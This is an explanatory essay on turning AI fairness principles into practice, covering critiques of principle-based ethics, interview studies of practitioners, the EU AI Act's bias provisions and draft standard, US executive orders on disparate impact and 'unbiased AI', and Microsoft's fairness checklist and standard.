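Even clear principles can conflict. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, compared AI ethics with bioethics and concluded that principles are often too broad to guide practice. They recommended that the field focus on the tensions that arise when people apply them. Once people recognise a tension, they can decide how to resolve it in a specific case and use that decision to write better guidelines. A related report, described in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, gives the example of automation that makes life more convenient but may undermine people's dignity or chances of self-actualisation.

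Fairness and privacy often conflict. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority needs to know which applicants belong to it. Many applicants would rather not disclose this, and, as Sahlgren notes, data protection rules and company policies often restrict access to such data. Even if both principles are clear, the employer can follow one more fully only by following the other less.

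Canca (2020) offers a way to make some of these conflicts easier to resolve. She separates core principles, such as respect for autonomy and justice, from instrumental ones, such as privacy and transparency, which people value because they protect something else. On this view, the employer should ask what privacy protects in this case instead of weighing it equally against fairness. If an independent auditor holds the ethnicity data and no recruiter can see it, the check may pose little threat to anyone's autonomy. This approach won't persuade people who think privacy matters for its own sake, and it doesn't help when two core principles conflict.

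A guideline can also give advice about trade-offs. Lundgren quotes a requirement that developers balance accuracy against the ability to explain a system's results, depending on how people will use the system. Under this requirement, accuracy may matter more in health care, explanations may matter more in policing, and the two may matter about equally in recruitment. This gives hospitals some help but recruiters very little. Sahlgren suggests other options, such as a fixed order of priority or a rule that developers consult the people affected before they decide.

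Conflicts between principles are a real difficulty, but they aren't a good reason to give up on principles. If a committee deleted privacy from its guideline, applicants would still have an interest in keeping their ethnicity private, and the developer would be less likely to notice that interest. Principlism was designed with such conflicts in mind, so it includes weighing principles as well as specifying them. Critics can fairly complain that many AI guidelines list principles without explaining who should weigh them or how.

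### Facts about the case

The third complaint is that nobody can derive a requirement from a principle alone. Mittelstadt writes that people also have to consider the technology, its use and the relevant local norms. This is true of every general rule. A surgeon cannot apply "respect autonomy" without finding out whether her patient is delirious, and nobody would call the principle defective for that reason.

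The complaint is more serious when the facts needed to apply a principle are unavailable. Emily can see how well the admitted students did, but she doesn't know how the rejected applicants would have done, so she can't directly calculate how many good applicants her model would turn away, or whether it would turn away more of them from one group. An employer has the same problem with people it never hired. Making the principle more precise wouldn't help, and might make matters worse by requiring a statistic Emily can't produce.

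Sahlgren accordingly sets two kinds of conditions for useful guidance. The framework has to be consistent, clear about when it applies and able to produce a verdict. The person using it has to understand it, have accurate information and be able to do what it requires. Guidance can fail if either kind of condition is unmet. Emily might have no data to use with an excellent framework, or her framework might not specify which groups to compare, even though her data are excellent.

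An ideal that nobody can meet yet may still be useful. Suppose Emily's framework requires two kinds of equality that no available model can achieve together. She can't use it to pick a model today, but she can use it to decide which disparities to try to reduce over time. Sahlgren calls this indirect guidance, which is probably more useful to a college that retrains its model every year than to one that has to buy a system next week.

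The need for facts is therefore an objection to organisations that publish a fairness principle without giving anyone the time, money or data access needed to apply it, not to fairness principles themselves.

### Principles as a starting point

Defenders of principles reply more generally that a principle is only meant to begin the work of specification. Seger, in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, accepts that principles have this role but thinks that pointing it out does little to defend them. Someone still has to define the principle, identify the situations where it matters, write rules for each and plan how to enforce them. Each step is slow and controversial, so organisations may be reluctant to take it.

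Mittelstadt would accept that principles are a starting point. He allows that, at best, a vague concept lets people work out requirements that suit the context. But he objects that developers have to do this work as they see fit, with no clear plan and often with commercial reasons to choose an easy interpretation.

The choice of interpretation also matters because it can be hard to undo. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* summarises research on how a broad principle narrows as people put it into practice. Some narrowing is inevitable, but the summary suggests asking how reversible the result is and how well it responds to complaints from outsiders. A company that treats "fair" as "passes the four-fifths rule" has narrowed the principle drastically. This may be reasonable if a rejected applicant can challenge the choice and get the company to reconsider, but it is much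 less so if the rule is built into software that nobody reviews.

Seger gives more weight to a second role for principles, their influence on professional culture. Before the modern principles of medical ethics, many doctors worked on the assumption that "doctor knows best". A doctor who still believes this may treat informed consent as a form to get signed. One who has come to value patients' autonomy will follow the same rule much better, by making sure that the patient understands the treatment and has had her questions answered. Similarly, a developer who cares about fairness may notice that managers' ratings of past employees are prejudiced, even if the company's checklist doesn't mention ratings.

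This is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Seger relies largely on the history of medicine, where new principles arrived together with scandals, laws and ethics committees, so it is hard to tell how much the principles contributed. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites partly fits Seger's view, since codes did make a difference when they were part of an organisation's culture. It also implies that publishing a principle and doing nothing more achieves little. Seger doesn't recommend that, and argues for binding rules supported by principles.

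Munn's strongest claim is that principles are dangerous because they divert money and expertise from better work. He gives no figures for how much is diverted, and no evidence that the same people would otherwise have done something more useful. Some of his alternatives depend on a view about fairness. For example, he praises researchers who built a new dataset, balanced by gender and skin type, to address errors in facial analysis. That project makes sense only if such systems ought to work about as well for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned men. Lundgren adds that many guidelines already recommend the auditing, transparency and consultation that Munn wants. Munn could fairly answer that recommending an audit is much easier than carrying one out.

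### Whether there is a gap at all

Most of these writers, including the defenders, assume that principles and practice are separate and that organisations need to connect them. Ruster and Davis (2025) question this in *The Gaps that Never Were*, arguing that talk of "bridging the gap" implies that principles and practices are separate, that the work runs in one direction, and that neither changes in the meantime. They then studied three startups that had AI products or projects and were revising both their principles and their practices. None of the three assumptions fitted well, as the startups worked on principles and practices together, moved back and forth between them, and changed their values as circumstances changed.

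For example, a team might begin with "treat applicants equally", discover that its data contain almost no older applicants, and decide that fairness also requires looking for people who are missing from the data. The team has then revised its principle because of what it learned in practice. Medicine revised its codes in a similar way, though over decades. But startups actively working on their principles are a favourable sample, so the findings are weak evidence about a large company that published a principle in 2018 and hasn't looked at it since.

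For *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (November 2026), Thao Do-Ngoc and Emma Carmel interviewed 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and the interviewees included police officers, researchers, charity workers and commercial developers. These people had an unusually strong commitment to an ethical aim, so if good intentions were enough, they should have agreed fairly closely about what responsible AI requires.

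Two interviewees approached privacy differently. N worked for an organisation that offers a support chatbot to possible victims of exploitation. N assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder and tried to make users untraceable, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses and includes a button for leaving quickly. E gathers intelligence from the dark web and other sources, and valued traces as a way to detect crimes. E accepted a duty to protect data already collected but thought that concern for privacy should not hold back an investigation into exploitation.

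Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute such differences partly to professional setting. Investigators worry most about missing a victim, people who support victims worry about exposing them, and companies tend to see exploitation in their supply chains as a business risk. These outlooks affect technical choices that may not look ethical, such as which records to link or what counts as a sign of trafficking. Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which a concern can get lost.

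| Stage | How a concern gets lost | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The person doesn't recognise it as a problem | An investigator, asked about profiling by nationality or race, had little to add |
| Weighing | Other priorities outweigh it | A specialist in business software explained that revenue had to come first |
| Acting | The person lacks resources or authority, or leaves it to someone else | A developer wanted to work closely with the affected community but had no funding to do so |
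| Building it in | The system reflects it only partly, or falls out of use | Some tools ended when staff left |

The investigator's response is the most relevant to discrimination. The investigator neither defended nor rejected racial profiling, and seemed to have no way of discussing it. A non-discrimination principle might have helped by prompting people to discuss the question before anybody built the system. It would have helped the developer without funding much less, because that developer already knew what they wanted to do.

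Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them and didn't observe them at work. They interviewed no trafficking survivors or exploited workers, and with only 14 interviewees from such different organisations, their study can't show how common each problem is. Still, other research also suggests that vagueness is only part of the explanation. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) grouped the reasons guidelines fail to affect practice into five areas. One was the abstract nature of the guidelines, and others included fragmented development work and a lack of people inside companies to argue for the guidelines. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* identified four common barriers, which included organisational culture and a lack of power to act but not vagueness.

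The newer research changes the recommended remedy more than it changes Mittelstadt's conclusion. N and E illustrate his point well, since both accepted some duty to respect privacy but drew nearly opposite requirements from it. An organisation that promises fairness and releases a discriminatory tool has also fallen short of its principle, whether or not "gap" is the best word for this. But the interviews count against Munn's description of AI development as a place where ethical questions never arise, since many of the interviewees had thought hard about them.

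One of these was K, who builds tools for police and border agencies. K warned that agencies buy systems without knowing how their developers built them, and might bias the data used to train them. K also objected to giving priority only to women and children, because men could then never count as highly vulnerable. This objection is much more specific than anything in the typical fairness guideline. K later developed a model for assessing vulnerability that put more emphasis on protecting people, but few others took it up. A better-worded principle would probably not have changed that, because K already had a clear idea of what fairness required and still needed an agency willing to use the model.

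## Fairness principles turned into law and standards: the European Union and the United States

A fairness principle has more force when a regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. The European Union has spent seven years turning one such principle into a legal duty, and European standards bodies are now drafting the tests. Each text builds on the one before, so tracing the principle through them shows which decisions are still left to the provider, the EU's term for a company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use.

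The US federal government also wants unbiased AI, but since 2025 it has moved away from comparing outcomes between groups and written a quite different idea of bias into its purchasing rules.

### The expert group's guidelines and questions

In 2018 the European Commission appointed an independent expert group on AI, which included ethicists, lawyers, machine learning researchers and trade unionists. The group received more than 500 comments on its first draft of the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* and presented the final version in April 2019 (European Commission, 2019). The fairness principle begins: "The development, deployment and use of AI systems must be fair." The experts acknowledged that people interpret fairness in many ways, and gave it "a substantive and a procedural dimension". Under the substantive dimension, benefits and costs should be distributed justly, and people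 should be free from unfair bias, discrimination and stigma. Under the procedural dimension, people should be able to contest a decision and seek redress.

This goes further than Microsoft's single sentence, since a rejected job applicant could cite the procedural part to demand a way to appeal. But an employer still could not tell from it how to distribute interviews justly.

The guidelines then break the principles down into seven requirements. One of them, "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", gives developers some specific tasks. They should remove discriminatory bias where possible when collecting data, make their products accessible to people of any age or ability, and consult people the system may affect. A company that never consulted disabled applicants would fall short of this requirement, whatever its view of fairness.

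The group also wrote a list of questions for developers to ask themselves. The questions in the 2019 pilot version, which *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes, include whether the team has "an adequate working definition of 'fairness'", whether it considered other definitions, and whether it has metrics to test the one it chose. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) reports that the group tested the list through 50 day-long interviews with companies, two surveys and an online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*.

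The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Its first question on bias is whether the developer has "a strategy or a set of procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". Another is whether the team consulted the affected communities about the right definition of fairness.

The questions make the choice of measure explicit. A team that took its measure from a software library would have to notice that it had adopted a definition of fairness, and that others exist. But the list does not rule out any answer, and nobody outside the company has to read them. In the earlier hiring example, a developer could equalise selection rates, error rates or reliability and truthfully answer yes to every question about definitions and metrics.

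Critics of the guidelines objected to industry's influence on the group, the loss of "red lines" that AI should never cross, and the lack of any body to enforce the guidelines. Stix reports these complaints but also finds that the guidelines had an unusually direct effect on policy, because the Commission based its planned legal obligations for high-risk AI on the seven requirements. Mittelstadt had allowed that AI ethics could count as a success if it led to regulation with clear duties. The guidelines did lead to regulation, though whether its duties are clear is a separate question.

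### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. The Act lists software for placing targeted job adverts as high-risk. Meta could still argue that its delivery software handles adverts of every kind and is not intended for recruitment, so it is unclear whether that software counts as high-risk.

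The Act's duties on providers are all more specific than to "be fair". Its main provision on bias is Article 10, which concerns data. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those they find. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

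*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) names three problems that such an examination might look for. A hiring tool's training data may include so few women over fifty that the tool judges them inaccurately. The labels may be prejudiced, for example if they come from managers' unfair ratings. Or a harmless-looking item, such as part-time work, may act as a proxy for sex.

Article 10 is much more specific than the guidelines about who must act and what counts as wrong. The duty is binding, and it refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, so a provider can't define discrimination to suit its product. *It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis of the Act, adds that providers must document how they test for bias and that appropriate measures must go beyond technical fixes. A company that reweighted its data without asking why so few older women applied might therefore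 not have done enough.

However, the article does not contain a fairness measure or a threshold, and the words "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave providers a lot of room. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* treats it as unsettled which biases in data produce discriminatory models and what evidence would show that a provider had tried hard enough to find and correct them.

Clean data also does not guarantee fair results, and Article 10 mostly concerns the data that goes into a hiring tool rather than the tool's effects on applicants. Article 15 of the Act separately addresses biased outputs, but *It's complicated* notes that this duty covers systems that keep learning after they go on sale. It aims to stop biased outputs from becoming the next round of inputs, as can happen with clicks on job adverts. For a hiring tool that doesn't change after its release, the provider would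 have to rely on Article 10 and on more general duties such as risk management.

The Act is most specific about the conflict between fairness and privacy that arises when a provider needs data on ethnicity to check for bias. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amending regulation (EUR-Lex), lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would do. They must limit access, record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The recitals, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), justify this by calling bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest".

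The amendment also extends the permission to companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI, but it does not require them to run the check. One condition is that no other party may have access to the data. This appears to make it harder to give the data to an independent auditor and keep it from the company, an arrangement many applicants would probably trust more.

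### When the duties apply

Providers of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers hiring, credit, education and welfare, must meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027 in the amending regulation adopted in July 2026.

The Act also has a large exemption for older systems. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. A company could sell a biased tool in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 10, provided the design did not change significantly. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so the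 exemption benefits private employers and their suppliers most.

The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

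The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the postponement only gave the EU more time and missed the real problem, which is that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems. She calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Most critics of the draft bias standard, by contrast, want it to demand more. Yet a small company that has to justify its data, its measures and its risk controls may well find the present requirements heavy, even though they leave the central choice to the company.

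### The draft standard and its bias profile

A technical standard is a document from a standards body that sets out procedures or tests. Standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has accepted one and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements of the AI Act that the standard covers. A provider who uses another method must show that that method meets those requirements. By October 2026, the Commission had accepted and published the reference for only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

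The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for it, opened it for public comment in October 2026. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), two other drafts, on data and on risk management, rely on it for their treatment of bias, so the choices made in it will affect more than one part of a provider's paperwork.

The draft's official scope, published by the German standards body DIN, covers the assessment and treatment of bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". (A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer.) This wording gives companies a surprisingly large part in deciding what counts as a problem. The scope also includes the phrase "in the context of the AI Act", so a provider presumably could not specify that illegal discrimination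 is acceptable.

In the procedure Napolitano describes, the provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. For each risk, the provider chooses a fairness measure and justifies the choice. Before running any tests, it then sets its error tolerances, meaning how large a gap it will accept. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

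Two providers could follow this procedure carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same product. Suppose both test the earlier hiring tool that equalised error rates and selected 45 people from group A and 24 from group B. They test it on many more applicants, in the same proportions.

| Part of the bias profile | First provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Group at risk | Group B | Group B |
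| Measure | Share of qualified applicants selected | Ratio of selection rates |
| Justification | Equally qualified people should have an equal chance | Past exclusion explains the gap in qualifications |
| Tolerance, fixed in advance | A gap of at most 5 percentage points | A ratio of at least 0.8 |
| Result | 80% in both groups, so it passes | 0.53, so it fails |

The profile would require each of these providers to commit to a view in writing, though it would not settle their disagreement. Lundgren wanted roughly this kind of commitment from fairness guidelines. An authority that later investigated the first provider could ask why it had ignored past exclusion, and the provider would have to defend a view it had recorded before it knew the results.

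Fixing the tolerance in advance matters for the same reason. Suppose a test shows that a tool misses 20% of qualified men and 31% of qualified women. A company that had set no limit could decide afterwards that any gap under 12 points was acceptable, whereas one that had written down a limit of 5 points would have to improve the tool or explain in its documentation why it changed the limit. Companies can still choose a generous tolerance at the start, so the rule mainly prevents them from loosening it after seeing the results.

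Napolitano reports that the draft also requires tests to show that a system is acceptable, so a provider can't presume it is until someone proves otherwise. This makes a big difference when data are scarce. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 50 qualified applicants in group A and 16 of 20 in group B. The measured gap is zero, but with so few people, the true gap could easily be as large as 20 points in either direction. Someone who had to prove the tool unfair would fail, and so would a provider who had to prove that the gap was below 5 points. Narrowing the uncertainty to about 5 points would take roughly 500 qualified applicants in each group. Finding that many is much harder for a small religious minority than for women, so the groups most in need of a careful test may be the hardest to test.

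The sister standard on risk management takes the same approach. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page from the Greek standards body ELOT. The EU has therefore turned the principle into a procedure that providers use to set their own thresholds.

### Objections to the European approach

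For most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor. Napolitano objects that this lets companies choose the measure and then judge whether they have met it. Providers can also declare that a listed system is not high-risk, but they can't do this for most tools that rank job applicants, because those tools profile individuals, and a listed system that does so always counts as high-risk.

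Defenders of self-assessment can point out that national authorities may demand the documentation, and that fines for breaking the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Compulsory audits would also need many people who understand bias testing, and a shortage of them has already delayed the standards. But the deterrent effect of fines depends on whether authorities are willing to check companies' assessments, and they will be competing for the same experts.

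Napolitano's other main objection, which seems stronger, is that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities. A rejected applicant has some rights to an explanation, but can't find out in advance which fairness objective the provider chose or how large a gap it considered acceptable. She argues that people "cannot contest what they cannot see". In the Facebook case, Global Witness had to buy adverts and infer the discrimination from who saw them.

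The 2026 amendments partly meet this objection. Under the revised Article 77, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain the documentation when they need it for their work. They go through the market surveillance authority, the national office that polices the Act, which must request the documentation from the company if necessary. An equality body such as the Dutch institute could therefore read a bias profile instead of relying on outside tests. Somebody still has to suspect discrimination first, which would be easier if at least a summary of each profile were published. Companies would probably object that publication could reveal trade secrets, but it is hard to see how the name of a measure and a tolerance would do so.

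Another weakness is that the draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. A hiring tool could recommend men and women at the same rate while recruiters mostly ignored its recommendations of women. A test of the output would not detect this. Providers don't control recruiters and may never learn whom they hired, so employers should share responsibility for testing outcomes, but the tests should still be done.

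Another question is who should decide how to measure fairness. *Standardised bias?* discusses limits of standard-setting related to feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and the experts on their committees are unelected. The draft leaves the choice of measure to providers, which avoids having those experts define fairness for the whole EU but gives the decision to companies that are also unelected.

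Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from the network of European equality bodies, discusses whether standards will decide when AI is too biased or discriminatory. Legally, they can't decide this alone. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to have met the AI Act, but a court can still find that the tool discriminates under equality law. In practice, a company with a complete bias profile will surely present it in court.

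### The US order on disparate impact

American law has long had its own doctrine, called disparate impact, for neutral rules that harm a group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could break the law, even without intending to discriminate, by setting requirements that excluded black workers and had no connection with the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991. The four-fifths rule is a rough test for disparate impact.

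On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order set a federal policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include it. It does not mention fairness measures for AI, but it affects them directly because disparate-impact cases against hiring tools usually start with a comparison of selection rates.

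The order's supporters believe that fairness means treating people as individuals. Groups can differ in results for many reasons, such as education, age or interests, and the order says the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. Employers may then hire by race to protect themselves. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives some support to this worry. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because hardly any black candidates would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who had done well.

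Critics reply that employers can overcome the presumption by showing that a requirement is job-related and necessary for the business. They also argue that intent is a poor test for discrimination by software. Nobody at Facebook seems to have decided to hide mechanics' jobs from women, and developers who never compare the results for men and women can honestly say they intended no discrimination. For AI in particular, a test of intent seems to give too little protection to applicants, who rarely see how a tool ranked them.

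The order has changed what federal agencies do more than what the law requires. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' complaints, told its staff to close those based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But a president can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own disparate impact suits against employers. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over forty pursue a joint claim that screening software from the company Workday had a disparate impact on their age group.

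### "Unbiased AI principles" for federal purchasing

Trump signed a second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

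The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Supporters argue that a government shouldn't pay for a tool that distorts history to meet a social goal, and that the decisions officials make with it affect citizens of every political view. They can add that the order regulates only what the government buys, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

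Critics doubt that the second principle is neutral. The order singles out one set of political ideas, and its description of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many researchers consider legitimate subjects of study. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the policy would discourage work on reducing bias and make models less accurate. Companies are also unlikely to maintain a separate model for the government, so the rules may affect products that other people use.

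The White House budget office, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance in December 2025 in memo M-26-04. Agencies that buy a language model must obtain its acceptable use policy, documents describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For some purchases they should ask for more, such as bias test results or details of how the developer trained the model. Contracts must make compliance with the principles a condition, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The order and the underlying principles have no expiry date, so they bind agencies until a president revokes them or a court intervenes.

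The memo makes the principles more specific in much the same way as the European draft. It specifies what vendors should document but sets no numerical limit on how biased a model may be. If an official asked a model about immigration and crime and found one answer truthful and another neutral, the memo would not settle which to prefer.

### Two ideas of bias

European law treats bias mainly as a cause of harm to people in protected groups, and a provider has to compare groups to find it. The American purchasing rules treat bias mainly as a slant in a model's answers to users. A company can meet both requirements by measuring how its hiring tool treats older women for the EU and disclosing the instructions it gives its language model to a US agency. Neither American order forbids a company from comparing groups.

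The European and American approaches can conflict when a company acts on a bias it finds in its model. Suppose a language model, asked to describe a typical engineer, nearly always describes a man. A developer might adjust it to describe women more often, to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. The EU expert group's guidelines would support some effort like this. The American order gives "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as an example of the ideology that agencies should avoid in the models they buy.

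A third order, from December 2025, applies the same reasoning to state laws. It criticises Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that the law might force models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. Equalising results does make predictions less accurate if the groups really differ, but if a tool learned the differences from prejudiced ratings, correcting it makes its predictions more accurate.

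## Fairness principles inside companies: Microsoft's checklist and standard, Google's revised principles

European and American rules let companies choose their own fairness measures, so whether a job applicant is treated "fairly" depends largely on how the company developing the AI interprets the word. Microsoft turned its one-sentence fairness principle into a checklist and later into an internal standard. Google, by contrast, shortened its public commitment on unfair bias in 2025.

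Researchers have also asked people who design, build, test or manage AI systems what happens to such principles at work. The answers suggest that vague wording causes trouble, but that even people who know what they want to do about fairness often lack the time or authority to do it.

### How Microsoft's checklist came about

Treating all people fairly is one of six principles that Microsoft lists, with reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability.

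By 2019 several organisations had written checklists to help developers apply principles like these, but few had involved the developers. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, thought this was risky, citing aviation, where aircraft manufacturers often wrote the pilots' checklists, airlines seldom adapted them, and pilots skipped items that seemed redundant. After several crashes in the 1980s, researchers traced much of the problem to the airlines' procedures and culture rather than to the lists.

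The four researchers (three Microsoft employees and an intern) recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 people about how they dealt with fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a checklist from existing lists and earlier research. In 27 workshops, 38 practitioners went through the draft item by item, using sticky notes to suggest changes and coloured dots to mark items that would be especially easy or hard to carry out.

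Few of the practitioners had a formal process for finding fairness problems. Often an engineer happened to notice a problem and mentioned it to whoever sat nearby. People who raised concerns worried about their careers, and one described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". The practitioners hoped a checklist would make such questions routine, so that nobody would be seen as a troublemaker for asking them. They wanted it to follow the stages of their existing work, include examples and templates, be easy for each team to adapt, and have the backing of senior managers.

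Some did not want numerical thresholds. One product manager warned that a list with a required number "becomes easy to game, without making things more fair". This worry is reasonable, since an employer could, for example, satisfy a rule about interview rates by interviewing extra women it had no intention of hiring. The researchers left thresholds out, which avoids this problem but lets a team under pressure set itself an easy target.

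The study recruited practitioners through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so they probably cared more about fairness than most of their colleagues. It collected their opinions on a checklist but did not test whether using one made any product fairer.

### One checklist item applied to a hiring tool

The finished list, Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist*, covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to its revision after launch. Item 2.3 comes closest to defining "fair". Under it, a team defines fairness criteria for the harms it has identified, plans how to assess them and decides how much deviation is acceptable.

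Suppose a team is building a tool that shortlists job applicants and has identified the risk that the tool will overlook qualified women. The team decides that the tool should select equal shares of qualified men and qualified women, but accepts a gap of up to 5 percentage points.

To test this, the team needs records in which someone has judged who is qualified. The item prompts the team to consider whether the people making such judgements might introduce bias. Managers' past ratings look risky for this reason, so the team asks a mixed panel to assess old applications with the names removed, until it has found 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women.

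Item 3.3 covers the test. The prototype selects 400 of the men (80%) and 355 of the women (71%), a gap of 9 points, so it fails. The team now has to revise the tool or, if it can't, document why, make contingency plans and consider abandoning the project. The team finds that the tool marks people down for career breaks, removes that information and tests again. This time the tool selects 395 men (79%) and 380 women (76%), a gap of 3 points, which is within the limit. It also selects slightly more unqualified applicants, and the team has to decide whether the smaller gap justifies this.

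Under item 6.2, the team keeps checking the criterion after launch and considers withdrawing the tool if it can't correct a failure. These later checks are harder than the first test because employers don't find out how rejected applicants would have performed. The panel would have to keep assessing samples of rejected applications, and someone would have to fund that work. Madaio and colleagues found that even teams that checked for fairness problems before release typically had no process for monitoring fairness afterwards.

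Under the checklist, the team chooses a criterion and a limit before it sees any results, much as it would under the draft European standard. Both allow almost any choice. The checklist also has no item on statistical uncertainty, so the team might not notice that its measured gap of 3 points is compatible with a true gap of about 8, which exceeds the team's limit.

According to the checklist's introduction, completing the items will not guarantee fairness, and the items are meant to prompt discussion. The hiring team used the list well by that standard, because working through it led them to notice how the tool treated career breaks.

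### From a checklist to a company standard

In June 2022 Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for the teams that develop its products. Microsoft says in the introduction that these teams needed "concrete and actionable guidance" on what the principles meant.

The Standard divides fairness into three goals. First, a system should work about equally well for different demographic groups. Second, systems that affect access to opportunities or resources, in areas such as employment, education and housing, should minimise differences in outcomes between groups. Third, systems that describe or depict people should minimise output that stereotypes, demeans or erases a group.

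Each goal requires a different test. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues showed why the goal of equal quality matters. They tested speech recognition systems from five companies, including Microsoft, and found that on average the systems got 35% of words wrong for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. They found this problem by comparing error rates, since comparing selection rates would have been meaningless when nobody was allocating jobs or loans.

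A hiring tool falls under the Standard's goal on opportunities. If the tool identifies the same share of qualified women as of qualified men but selects half as many women as men overall, the team still has to examine that difference in outcomes. It could argue that a difference in qualifications justifies the gap, since minimising a difference does not necessarily mean eliminating it. The team also chooses the measures and sets the largest gap it will accept before release. The Standard is therefore more definite than the checklist about what a team must do, but it does not contain a threshold for hiring.

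Microsoft's training page *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI* words the principle differently: "Treat similar people and cases similarly by design, and test to reduce bias." This wording is about individuals, whereas the Standard's goals compare groups. A tool that gives every applicant with a career break the same low score treats similar cases similarly but may still shortlist far fewer women. A developer who had read only the training page could reasonably think the tool was fair.

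Microsoft researchers returned to the checklist in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), for which Madaio, Chen and colleagues asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they had adapted it. General-purpose resources often aren't specific enough for a particular product, so the practitioners had to work out what each item meant for theirs. This created extra work and new arguments about values, and it was not always clear who was responsible for the result. But adapting the checklist also helped teams develop a shared vocabulary for fairness.

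Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, note that data scientists and product managers built the adapted items into their existing tools, while earlier studies had rarely found fairness checklists in everyday use. That is encouraging, but it also means that a written checklist isn't specific enough on its own. Each product team still has to adapt the items, and needs people with time to do it.

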